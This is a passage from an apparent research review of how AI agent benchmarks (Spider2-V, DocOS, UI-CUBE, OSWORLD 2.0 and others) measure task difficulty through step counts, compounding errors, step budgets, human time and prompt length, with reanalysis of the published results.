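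Wang and colleagues have a good model for the fourth and fifth rules, although they labeled agent steps instead of counting the shortest route. A reviewer labels each attempt without seeing the first annotator's labels, then compares the two sets. If the labels differ on more than 5% of the steps, the task goes back for rework. Before this comparison, agreement (kappa) was 0.987 on which subgoal a step was aimed at, 0.940 on whether it completed the subgoal, and 0.869 on whether it made progress, which is more a matter of opinion.

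For step counts, the most useful measures of disagreement are the share of tasks with different counts, the average difference, and the share of tasks that would change bands. The last can be large even when the counts differ by only one step. Suppose tasks are spread evenly across the medium band and every count is off by one, equally often too high and too low. A third of the medium tasks would end up in the wrong band in DocOS, whose medium band covers only 5, 6 and 7 steps, compared with a tenth in Spider2-V, whose medium band covers ten values.

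## Whether more steps mean a harder task

A task with more steps gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Benchmark designers rely on this when they sort tasks by length. A simple model shows how large the effect should be if tasks differ only in their number of steps.

### Compounding errors

Suppose an agent gets each step right with the same probability $p$, mistakes at different steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent's success rate on tasks with $n$ steps is then:

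$$P(n) = p^n$$

Under this model, even a fairly reliable agent fails most long tasks. If it gets 95% of steps right, it completes 81% of 4-step tasks, 60% of 10-step tasks and 32% of 22-step tasks.

The 2024 results for GPT-4o on Spider2-V fit well with the assumption that every action has the same independent chance of success. Cao and colleagues report success rates of 38.8% on easy tasks (4.0 actions on average), 9.7% on medium tasks (9.6 actions) and 1.2% on hard tasks (22.0 actions). The easy tasks imply a success rate of $0.388^{1/4.0}$, or about 0.79, per action. At that rate, GPT-4o should complete 10.3% of tasks with 9.6 actions and 0.5% of tasks with 22.

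More steps could also plausibly make a task harder because each step is another chance to make a mistake the agent can't undo. When agents in Spider2-V got a button's coordinates wrong, they opened the wrong window and couldn't find their way back. Recovery still seems rare in much newer agents. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, recovering from errors and repairing their effects took up less than 7% of every agent's activity.

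Agents would succeed much more often if they recovered better from mistakes. If an agent notices and fixes a share $r$ of its mistakes, its reliability per step rises from $p$ to $p + (1-p)r$. By this formula, fixing half of its mistakes would have raised GPT-4o's predicted success rate on tasks with 9.6 actions from 10% to 34%.

### How much the Spider2-V fit proves

The close match is partly luck. GPT-4o completed 38 of the 98 easy tasks, so its true success rate on such tasks could be from about 29% to 48%. From those limits, the model predicts a success rate of between 5% and 18% on medium tasks. GPT-4o completed one of the 86 hard tasks, so its true rate on those could be from almost zero to about 6%.

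A power law also fits, with the success rate falling as a power of the step count instead of exponentially. Extrapolated from the easy and medium bands, it predicts a 2.6% success rate in the hard band, or two successes, while GPT-4o had one. If errors compound, each extra step removes the same share of the remaining successes, whereas under the power law each doubling of the step count does, so the tenth step removes a much smaller share than the second. Three bands with so few successes can't distinguish between the two curves.

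It would be better to fit the model to individual tasks, because a band's success rate is the average of $p^n$ over its tasks, which is higher than $p$ raised to their average length. For example, the model predicts a success rate of 8.3% at a length of 10.5 actions, but an average of 13.5% for two tasks with 6 and 15 actions, whose average length is also 10.5.

The 15-turn limit is a bigger problem. A hard task needs 22 actions on average, so an agent had to average about 1.5 actions per turn with none wasted. An agent that always gave one action per turn would have failed all 86 hard tasks even if it never made a mistake. Compounding errors and the turn limit would each lead to a success rate near zero on the hard tasks, so the observed 1.2% doesn't show which was responsible.

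Tasks can also differ in the kind of work they require. GPT-4o completed 20.1% of the tasks that need only the graphical interface, 10.6% of those that also need code or commands, and 7.1% of those that need only code or a command line. The last rate is very uncertain because that group has only 28 tasks. One typed command can replace many clicks, so a task with few actions may still be hard. And if long tasks more often combine clicking and coding, some of the apparent effect of length comes from the difficulty of the code.

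### The same model on DocOS

The model in which every step has the same chance of success fits the DocOS results poorly. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best agent that Liu and colleagues tested, completed 30.9% of the easy tasks, which average 3.13 steps. That implies a reliability of 0.69 per step, from which the model predicts completion rates of 11.3% for the medium tasks and 1.3% for the hard ones. The agent completed 17.3% of the medium tasks and 13.1% of the hard ones, which is 34 hard tasks compared with the three predicted.

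The results for the other agents don't follow the model either. The last column of this table gives the number of attempts that best explains each agent's published rates:

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Attempts (inferred) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 30.86% | 17.32% | 13.08% | 520 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 20.99% | 7.82% | 10.00% | 520 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 9.88% | 6.15% | 3.85% | 520 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.41% | 3.35% | 3.85% | 520 |
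| GELab-Zero-4B-preview | 5.17% | 6.63% | 2.12% | 413 |
| Aguvis-7B | 5.97% | 1.23% | 1.29% | 462 |

Liu and colleagues write that performance "consistently degrades as task difficulty increases". All six agents did worse on hard tasks than on easy ones, but only UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-Owl-7B declined both from easy to medium and from medium to hard. MAI-UI-8B did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, though the difference of 2.2 points has a standard error of 2.7 and may well be chance. Together, the four agents with 520 attempts completed 17.3% of the easy tasks, 8.7% of the medium ones and 7.7% of the hard ones. Nothing here suggests that a DocOS task with 12 steps is much harder than one with 6.

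The way DocOS counts steps is probably part of the reason. The "hard" Zotero task, for instance, can take fewer clicks than the "easy" IntelliJ IDEA one. Such miscounts put tasks in the wrong band, which makes the bands look more alike than they are.

The mix of applications may matter as well. Blender tasks average 5.16 documented steps, compared with 6.92 for PyCharm and 12.17 for Grafana. If agents find Blender's crowded 3D interface especially difficult, many short tasks will be hard for reasons unrelated to length. Nobody can check this without success rates for each application.

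The assumption that every task has the same $p$ is also doubtful. An agent that knows where to find a command may go through a long procedure with hardly a mistake, whereas an agent that doesn't will fail at the start of a short one. Suppose UI-TARS-1.5-7B gets 98.5% of steps right in 15% of the tasks and 58% of steps right in all the others. The predictions then look very different:

| Band | Average steps | Observed | One reliability for all tasks | Two kinds of task |
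|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 3.13 | 30.9% | 30.9% (fitted) | 29.8% |
| Medium | 5.81 | 17.3% | 11.3% | 17.3% |
| Hard | 11.56 | 13.1% | 1.3% | 12.8% |

The good fit doesn't prove there are two kinds of task, because three adjustable numbers can match almost any three success rates. But it shows why the curve can flatten. After a few steps, the agent has already failed most of the tasks it finds difficult, and the remaining successes come from tasks it can do at almost any length.

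### Discrepancies in the DocOS results

How much the DocOS bands show depends partly on which tasks the agents attempted. The 520 attempts inferred for four of the agents consist of 81 easy, 179 medium and 260 hard tasks. The rates for GELab-Zero-4B-preview fit 58 easy, 166 medium and 189 hard tasks, and those for Aguvis-7B fit 67, 163 and 232, although other combinations may also fit these two agents.

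Unlike the execution scores, the search scores fit the full collection of 817 tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B's rates for finding the right documentation page match 118 successes in 265 easy tasks, 118 in 298 medium tasks and 109 in 254 hard tasks. These add up to 345 of 817, or 42.23%, which is the published overall rate. So Liu and colleagues very likely ran this agent's searches on the whole collection but its execution on a smaller set.

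The smaller set leaves out most of the easy tasks, which make up 32% of the full collection but only 16% of the 520 attempts. If UI-TARS-1.5-7B had the same success rate in each band on the missing tasks, its rate on the full collection would be 20.4% instead of 17.3%.

Liu and colleagues report 260 hard tasks, six more than the collection contains. They may have used an earlier version of it, repeated some attempts or sorted the tasks differently. If they sorted the tasks differently, the published average lengths wouldn't describe the tasks used to calculate the success rates, and any test of the compounding model on these data would be unreliable.

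A separate figure in the paper plots success against the number of steps, and it contradicts the table of results. According to Liu and colleagues, most agents with documents complete nearly 100% of single-step tasks, and almost all agents drop to nearly 0% above four steps. But every medium and hard task has more than four steps, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 65 of them, which is 72% of all its successes.

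The results for single-step tasks are also odd. Qwen3-VL-8B completed only six easy tasks, so if it was one of the agents with a near-perfect rate on single-step tasks, there were at most about six of them. Liu and colleagues also report that agents without documents often complete almost none of these tasks. Yet removing the documents lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's overall rate by just 0.22 points, or about one task in 520. The contrast at one step may therefore depend on one or two tasks.

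The figure may show something else, such as the share of attempts in which the judge credited at least that many steps. That would explain a curve that starts high and falls, but not why agents without documents start near zero. Until Liu and colleagues publish the results for each task, the figure is poor evidence that agents fail beyond four steps.

### A cliff that compounding would produce

*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from the automation company UiPath. It has 136 simple tasks, such as picking a date, and 90 complex ones, such as copying data between forms or filing an expense report in a mock business application. People needed an average of 5.6 steps for the simple tasks and 41.4 for the complex ones. Agents completed 67% to 85% of the simple tasks but 9% to 19% of the complex ones.

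Cristescu and colleagues call this a "capability cliff" and see it as evidence of fundamental limits in agents' memory, planning and coordination. Agents' success rates fell from 68–87% of the human rate on simple tasks to 15–32% on complex ones. The researchers argue that these percentages would have stayed the same if length were the only problem.

The compounding model predicts this fall without assuming such limits. If an agent gets a share $p_a$ of steps right and a person gets $p_h$, the agent's success rate relative to the person's on a task of $n$ steps is $(p_a/p_h)^n$, which shrinks with every added step if the person is more reliable. The reliability figures in the following table come from the simple tasks alone. The agents with two names combine UiPath's system with a planning model from OpenAI or Google.

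| | Simple tasks | Reliability per step | Complex tasks, predicted | Complex tasks, observed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UIPathScreenAgent with GPT-5 | 84.8% | 97.1% | 29.6% | 19.4% |
| UIPathScreenAgent with GPT-5 mini | 77.0% | 95.4% | 14.5% | 18.4% |
| OpenAI-computer-use-preview | 70.3% | 93.9% | 7.4% | 10.5% |
| UIPathScreenAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 93.5% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 66.7% | 93.0% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
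| People | 97.9% | 99.6% | 85.5% | 61.2% |

Four of the five agents did better on the complex tasks than they would have if their reliability at each step were constant. The fall from about 70% to about 10% is therefore not evidence that agents are especially weak at long workflows. They may be, but a test would have to show that they do worse than compounding errors alone would explain.

People did considerably worse than predicted, which suggests that the complex tasks were harder in other ways too. The testers had never used the applications, some tasks required them to type data in a strict format by hand, and one mistake could invalidate a long attempt.

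The predictions are rough. The average of 41.4 steps gives equal weight to seven groups of tasks, including a project board group that took people only 3.8 steps. Weighting by the number of tasks raises the average to about 53 steps, which lowers the prediction to 21% for the GPT-5 agent and 2% for Claude. The agents may also not have attempted all the tasks that people did, because 14 of the 15 published success rates on complex tasks are consistent with 67 tasks rather than 90.

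Difficulty can change a lot while the number of required steps stays about the same. In the same study, Cristescu and colleagues ran every task at three screen resolutions. Claude completed 89.0% of the simple tasks at 1024 by 768 pixels but only 37.5% on a 4K screen, and the GPT-5 agent fell from 94.1% to 69.1%. A larger screen may save some scrolling, but the agent has to place each click more precisely. In the compounding model, Claude's drop corresponds to its reliability per step falling from 98% to 84%. Step count alone therefore describes difficulty poorly, because the risk of failure at each step depends on the screen and the agent.

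### Longer tasks on phones and desktops

Tasks with more steps also seem to be harder for agents on phones. In *DigiData*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 309 goals in 37 Android apps. Success rates tended to fall as the number of steps people needed rose. Sun and colleagues present this result as preliminary and warn that the number of steps is an imperfect measure of complexity.

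Sun and colleagues also sorted the goals by whether an average user could work out each step from the screen. Searching for dog videos on YouTube is intuitive, while turning off the "stable volume" setting is not, and many people would have to look it up. They point out that unintuitive goals aren't necessarily longer. Designers of manual-based tasks often choose functions that people need to look up, so even a three-step task can be hard if nobody would guess the first step.

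The best agent also did better in familiar apps, completing 51.0% of goals in apps that were in its training data but 36.7% in apps from categories it had never seen. An unfamiliar app probably makes each step more likely to fail, however many steps the task has.

For longer work, *OSWORLD 2.0* measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take less than 45 minutes. No agent in the comparison completed more than 10% of those that take between 137 and 163 minutes, or any of the longer ones. The benchmark has only 108 tasks, so each group is small. If the group of longest tasks had 18, for example, an agent that completed none of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 15%.

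The relation is far from perfect even there. Tasks that people find easy often remain hard for agents. In one group of six tasks, the screen keeps changing between when the agent sees it and when the agent acts. One is a booking task with a moving pop-up window. A person can follow the window and click on it, but an agent that works from still screenshots may aim at a place the window has already left, which can make even a single click very hard.

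### Steps needed and steps taken

All the results so far concern how much work a task requires. Studies of the steps an agent actually took measure something different, and their results may appear to contradict the evidence that longer tasks are harder.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on 100 programming tasks, with five attempts at each. Within each model, the correlation between the number of steps in an attempt and its score was between −0.15 and +0.17. Even a correlation of 0.17 would explain only about 3% of the variation in scores. Models that took more steps did not consistently score higher either. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7% with a median of 33 steps, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% with 160, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0% with 166.

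Long tasks may still be harder than short ones. An agent may take many steps because the task is hard, which lowers scores, or because it tests its work carefully, which raises them. The two effects can cancel out. Vrdoljak and colleagues also selected tasks that are difficult for current models, so the collection lacks the easy tasks that would make a relation between length and score easier to see.

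The researchers' handling of very long attempts may have weakened the correlation further. They discarded and reran attempts that reached the 1,000-step limit or the output limit. This affected 55 attempts by Gemini 3.8 Flash, about one for every nine that counted, and 27 by Claude Opus 5.5. If most of these would have scored badly, leaving them out removed some of the clearest examples of long failures. A fair analysis would report the correlation with and without them.

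The amount of text an agent writes is no better as a measure of difficulty. *AgentCompass* (Chen, Ding et al., 2026) found that models with longer outputs generally scored higher on programming tasks, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro was an exception. On tool-use and web-search tasks, GPT-5.5 did well with fairly short outputs. Long outputs can also come from failure. The main problem in faulty attempts was repetitive text for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and repeated tool calls for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

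How an agent sends its actions can change its step count without changing the task. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 took an average of 190.5 steps per task when it could make only one tool call at a time, and 103 when it could combine several calls in one step. It completed 18.5% of the tasks in the first setting and 20.6% in the second, so the step count fell by almost half without a similar drop in difficulty.

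### Failures caused by the step budget

A budget turns length into failure even if the agent does nothing wrong. Suppose an agent takes $k$ agent steps for every step the task needs, and the researchers stop it after $B$ agent steps. The compounding model then becomes:

$$P(n) = \begin{cases} p^n & \text{if } kn \le B \\ 0 & \text{if } kn > B \end{cases}$$

In UI-CUBE, agents took between 1.2 and 3.3 times as many steps as people. With DocOS's budget of 50 steps, an agent with $k = 3$ could not finish any task that needs more than 16 steps. The limit of 16 counts steps the agent has to carry out, not documented steps.

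Most agents would probably run out of steps on the Godot task from DocOS, in which the agent builds a score display for a game. Creating and naming the display's five objects takes roughly 30 atomic actions, and setting up the score label takes another 18. An agent that performs one action per step would have almost no steps left to configure the other objects, write the code and connect the display to the game. If it fails, the result is very weak evidence about whether it understood the manual.

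Researchers can check whether a step limit is causing failures by giving the same agent a larger budget. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps, so its failures evidently didn't come from a lack of steps. Liu and colleagues report only one budget for DocOS, so we can't tell how many failures the limit caused. Benchmark designers should at least publish how many attempts ended at the limit and set each task's budget in proportion to the actions it needs.

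### Human time

A step count treats all steps equally, although some take much more thought than others. The time a person needs reflects some of this difference. In UI-CUBE, tasks in a mock version of SAP's inventory software took people fewer steps than tasks in a mock version of Salesforce's customer database (33.6 against 55.5), but more time (183 seconds against 123). People also completed slightly fewer of the SAP tasks (50% against 62.5%), though with eight tasks per application, the difference is only one task.

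METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. Its best-known measure, a model's time horizon, is the length of task that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. Most of METR's tasks involve software development or similar work.

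A time horizon measured on one kind of work doesn't carry over to other kinds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed less than a quarter of the desktop tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* that take a person under 45 minutes. Both models are older than the best ones in METR's report, and the tasks and scoring differ, which explains part of the gap. But the gap is so large that an hour of programming and an hour of office software work are very unlikely to be equally difficult for an agent.

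The time a person needs for a task also depends on their experience. Someone who uses Zotero every day can merge two entries in seconds, while a newcomer might spend five minutes reading the manual first. For manual-based tasks, designers should record both times. The newcomer's extra time would give a rough measure of how much the task depends on knowing the procedure, which the number of clicks doesn't measure.

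### Difficulty from the agents' own results

The most direct measure of difficulty is the share of agents that fail a task. It requires no assumptions about steps or time, but it can't explain why agents fail, and it changes with the group of agents tested. It also hides differences in which tasks each agent fails. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the two best models' task scores had a correlation of only 0.42. On one task about cancelling jobs in a queue, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in every attempt, while the much weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

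Item response theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people, improves on simple failure rates by estimating the difficulty of tasks and the ability of agents together. In its simplest form, agent $i$ completes task $j$ with probability:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the agent's ability and $b_j$ is the task's difficulty. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half of the time. If the difficulty is one unit higher, the agent succeeds 27% of the time, and if it is one unit lower, 73%. A computer program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

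Estimating each agent's ability while accounting for task difficulty would be useful for DocOS because its agents seem to have attempted different sets of tasks, and a raw success rate favors agents that happened to get easier ones. This only works if the sets overlap enough and attempts aren't missing because of how the agents performed.

Six weak agents don't provide enough data, however. Their success rates in DocOS add up to 44.4%, so even if no two agents completed the same task, at least 55% of the tasks had no success. The model can't rank those tasks by difficulty, because all six agents failed every one of them. Researchers would need results from many more agents, including some that complete most of the tasks.

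The model also describes each agent by a single ability, which is probably not enough for computer use. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, which of two task types was harder depended on the agent. GPT-5.5 had a higher partial score on tasks that require visual precision (51.2) than on tasks in which the agent has to know when to ask the user a question (43.1), while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.9 on the first type and 52.0 on the second.

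With enough results, researchers could use the same model to test whether length matters. They would replace each task's difficulty with a formula such as:

$$b_j = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log n_j + \beta_2 u_j + \gamma_{\text{app}(j)}$$

where $n_j$ is the fewest atomic actions that complete the task, $u_j$ is 1 if an average user would have to look up the procedure and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma_{\text{app}(j)}$ is a separate adjustment for each application. If $\beta_1$ stayed clearly above zero, longer tasks would be harder even among tasks in the same application that are equally easy to work out. None of the studies above separates these effects.

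An experiment could separate them more cleanly by varying only the length. In the Zotero task, a designer could prepare libraries with one, two or five pairs of duplicate entries and ask the agent to merge them all. Suppose the agent completes 60% of the tasks with one pair. If its failures come from independent random slips, it should complete only about 8% of the tasks with five pairs ($0.6^5$). If it fails because it sometimes never finds the merge command, its success rate should stay near 60%, since an agent that has merged one pair knows how to merge the rest. The step budget would have to grow with the number of pairs so that the agent doesn't fail the longest version just by running out of steps.

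## What prompt length measures

DocOS also reports an average prompt length for each difficulty band, and this average rises with the number of steps. Longer text could make a task harder, because the model has more to read before each action, or easier, if the extra text explains what to do. Which is more plausible depends on what text the researchers counted.

### Four parts of a prompt

At every agent step, the agent's model receives a new prompt, made up of four kinds of text. Researchers usually measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In Spider2-V, Cao and colleagues used these amounts:

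| Part | Content | Size in Spider2-V |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | the goal, sometimes with the steps | 37.1 on average (short version) or 191.5 (detailed version) |
| Documentation | passages from the manual | four passages of up to 512 tokens each |
| Fixed text | the agent's role, the list of actions, the answer format | the same for every task |
| Screen and history | what the agent sees now and what it did before | up to 5,000 tokens of text describing the screen, plus a history of up to three steps |

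Cao and colleagues don't give a unit for the instruction lengths, which are probably in words or tokens. Either way, even the detailed instruction is a small part of the prompt.

The history grows during the attempt and can soon exceed everything else. Suppose an agent keeps its full record. Let $F$, $I$ and $D$ be the tokens in the fixed text, instruction and documentation, and let each step add $h$ tokens. The prompt at step $t$, and the sum of all prompts over $T$ steps, are then:

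$$L_t = F + I + D + ht \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t = T(F+I+D) + h\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

OSWorld-Pro gives a rough idea of $h$. Wang and colleagues had a model judge read complete recorded attempts, and its input averaged 144,566 tokens for about 55 steps, or about 2,600 tokens per step. An agent that reread its whole record at that rate would have more than 140,000 tokens in its last prompt and about 4 million in all 55 prompts together. A 23-word instruction would make up less than 0.1% of that total.

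Many agents therefore keep only part of the history. Cao and colleagues found that success rose steadily as they increased the history from zero to three steps. They stopped at three because of input limits and cost.

*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) argues that how well a model reasons depends on the length of its longest single prompt, not on the total number of tokens. If an agent hands parts of a task to helpers with separate prompts, the longest prompt gets shorter, but the total can rise because the main agent has to repeat information for each helper.

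Separate prompts can also lower the total number of input tokens if they leave out history that a subtask doesn't need. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) recalculated recorded sessions as if each independent subtask had its own history. This would have saved 8% of the input tokens in the shortest task and 33% in the longest. Recalculating old sessions doesn't show whether the agents would have worked as well with less history.

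### What DocOS counts

Liu and colleagues give neither a unit nor a definition for their prompt lengths:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average steps | 3.13 | 5.81 | 11.56 | 6.72 |
| Average prompt length | 887 | 1,287 | 2,204 | 1,442 |

The prompt length figure must cover more than the instruction. The 14 instructions printed with the complete examples have 15 to 33 words each, with an average of 23. The longest has only 240 characters, so the instructions alone would be too short even if the figure counts characters.

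Liu and colleagues may have counted the characters in the instruction and the documented steps together. Prompt length rises by 149 characters per added step from easy to medium tasks, and by 160 from medium to hard. A written step is often about that long. In the Zotero example on merging duplicates, the eight steps average 158 characters.

But this explanation doesn't fit Notepad++. The printed Notepad++ example has about 1,300 characters, including all nine steps, while the prompts for the three Notepad++ tasks average 4,206. The other two tasks would have to average about 5,700 characters, with only seven or eight steps each. The count therefore most likely includes text from the manual page, at least for some applications. Liu and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the prompts, but it contains only those for judging attempts and selecting manual pages, not the agent's own prompt.

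The average prompt lengths for the bands add almost no information to the step counts, whatever unit the lengths are in. A straight line of length against steps, drawn through the easy and hard bands, predicts a length of 1,305 for the medium band, which is within 2% of the published figure. If the length includes the documented steps, part of this relation is automatic, because each added step lengthens the prompt. The fall in success from easy to hard tasks therefore can't show whether longer text causes any failures.

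Liu and colleagues set out to examine how document length affects success, but their figure varies only the number of steps. They also suggest that long documents distract some agents, without reporting results by length.

### Long pages with few steps

The close relation between steps and length largely disappears when the 20 applications are compared with each other. These are some of the extremes, with PyCharm for comparison:

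| Application | Average steps | Average prompt length | Length per step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Signal | 8.33 | 760 | 91 |
| Grafana | 12.17 | 1,172 | 96 |
| PyCharm | 6.92 | 1,479 | 214 |
| NetBeans | 9.75 | 3,862 | 396 |
| Godot | 7.29 | 3,021 | 414 |
| Visual Studio Code | 8.42 | 3,617 | 430 |
| Notepad++ | 8.00 | 4,206 | 526 |

Across all 20 applications, the correlation between average steps and average prompt length is only 0.25. With so few applications, its 95% interval is wide, from about −0.2 to 0.6. Weighting the applications by number of tasks raises the correlation to 0.49. Removing the four applications whose lengths exceed 3,000 lowers the unweighted correlation to about 0.17, so these outliers don't explain why it is weak.

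The bands can still lie almost on a straight line because each one is an average over more than 250 tasks, most of them from a few applications with similar manuals. A longer procedure usually takes more text within the same manual, but differences in writing style between manuals can be much larger than differences in the number of steps.

The printed Grafana and Notepad++ examples, which both have nine documented steps, show how this happens. The Grafana steps are mostly single clicks, such as opening the Network tab or saving the file, and average 69 characters. The Notepad++ steps average 133 because they include command syntax, alternatives and a security warning. Style therefore accounts for a factor of about two in these examples, while the average length per step differs by a factor of more than five. The rest probably comes from text around the steps. The printed Godot and NetBeans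 tasks, for instance, come from programming tutorials, which tend to contain code and long explanations.

Sorting tasks by prompt length would therefore put many Notepad++ tasks among the hardest, even if an agent only has to type one command and click Run.

### When more text makes a task easier

Spider2-V has a short and a detailed version of each instruction, which allows a simple test of whether more detail helps. The detailed version is about five times as long, and in 2024 it raised GPT-4o's success rate from 11.3% to 16.2%. The benchmark's 494 tasks appear to be 247 goals in two versions each, because these rates fit 28 successes in 247 short versions and 40 in 247 detailed ones, which together give the overall rate of 13.8%.

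With 247 tasks per version, the 4.9-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points if we treat the two groups as independent. The detailed instructions probably helped, but chance could explain the gap. Comparing the two results for each goal would be more precise.

Newer models seem to gain less from such detail. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 169 phone tasks in *How GUI Agents Fail*, giving each task with a concise and a detailed instruction. The concise one states the goal and any necessary conditions, and the detailed one adds a route that a person has checked. The extra detail made almost no difference overall, as the models succeeded in 639 of 1,859 attempts with the detailed instructions and 655 with the concise ones.

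| Model | Concise | Detailed |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41.4% | 51.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.4% | 10.1% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did considerably better when the instructions listed the steps, but six of the 11 models did worse, including UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best agent in the main DocOS results. The detailed instructions did make successful attempts more direct, with agents straying from the known routes in 37% of their successes, compared with 46% under concise instructions. Many of these models could evidently find a route without help, or failed for reasons that a list of steps didn't fix.

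An instruction can also be short because it leaves out something the agent needs. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 tasks from two earlier benchmarks for agents that work through software tools. Each task has a full version and six others in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the rules are ambiguous or missing. Five models ran in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's prompts and tools. An attempt succeeds only if the agent completes the original task and follows its rules.

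| Version | Completed | Successful | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 77.0% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

A shorter instruction can make agents use more tokens. Every incomplete version increased token use compared with the full one, by between 12% and 69%. The increase was largest when the context was unclear, plausibly because agents had to look for the right data source and compare several candidates.

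The success rate for missing rules was zero only because agents broke rules they had never seen. They still completed as many tasks as with the full version. Agents that asked for clarification got no answer, so a sensible question could count as a failure. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised the success rate for missing goals from 12.5% to 36.6%, still less than half the rate for the full version.

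Some DocOS instructions have the same defect, such as the Notepad++ one that doesn't specify which command to run. An agent may fail this task because the prompt is too short rather than too long.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varies instructions even more systematically, with 32 versions for each of 69 groups of tasks in software operations. Designers of manual-based tasks could do the same on a smaller scale. For the Zotero task, they could remove the article's title, the request for the full journal name and the warning not to change anything else, one at a time, and see which errors each omission causes.

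### When more text makes a task harder

To test the effect of length itself, researchers have to add text without adding useful information. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) took short problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects and put unrelated essays between the facts and the question. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite all the facts exactly in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

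Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues repeated the test with blank spaces. They then masked the extra tokens, so that the model couldn't read them but the facts and the question stayed just as far apart. Accuracy still fell, and with 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost 21.1 points on the multiple-choice problems and 19.6 points on school mathematics.

Larger models of that period were mostly less sensitive. With 30,000 blank spaces added, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on the mathematics problems and 1.0 on the multiple-choice ones, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the mathematics problems. The results for Claude are hard to use because the table gives the same figures for two tasks, probably by mistake.

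Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that masking measures the effect of length. Masked tokens leave a large gap in the positions the model works with, and models don't encounter such gaps in training. Liu instead compared different kinds of added text in a simple search task. The model had to report a four-digit code for a noun such as "river", and some of the added statements gave codes for other nouns or a different code for the same noun. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, had these results:

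| Added text | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Neutral text, 32,000 tokens | 96–99% |
| The same text, masked | 48–54% |
| Competing statements, 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | 11–21% |

A model's attention mechanism makes this result plausible. To produce its next word, the model gives each earlier token a share of its attention. The share of the relevant token is:

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

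Here $s^*$ is the score of the relevant token and $s_j$ are the scores of the others. If the relevant token scores 5, it keeps 69% of the attention against ten thousand irrelevant tokens that each score −5, but only 25% against three competitors that also score 5. In Liu's data, the relevant token's share of attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the added text hurt the model's performance, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. Liu didn't manipulate attention directly, so the data don't prove that losing attention caused the errors.

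The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Liu's main task only requires finding a fact, whereas Du and colleagues mostly asked models to reason with facts they had found. When Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on multiple-choice questions, 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered accuracy only from 59.1% to 57.5%, but the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%. Liu didn't test longer neutral text on these questions, so length could still matter for reasoning. Both studies used mostly small models, so the effects may be much larger or smaller in the best models of late 2026.

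Liu's result is especially relevant here because manual pages usually contain text that could mislead an agent. The Anki page on display problems, for example, gives steps for turning software rendering both on and off, and PyCharm's manuals use two names for the same command. A few such conflicts could plausibly confuse an agent more than several pages about unrelated features.

Neither study tested an agent at work. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) comes closer. The agent first completes one part of a web task. The researchers then insert records of unrelated tasks until the history reaches between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens, and ask for a second part that depends on the first. The baseline is the same task without the inserted records. This resembles real use, but the inserted records look much like the agent's own work, so the design increases both the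 length and the amount of competing text.

Shortening the history can also make agents take more turns. During one training run in *T1* (2026), 98.3% of attempts to summarize the full history failed because of a configuration error, and the agents kept only a short fragment of it. They repeated work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

### Measuring and testing length

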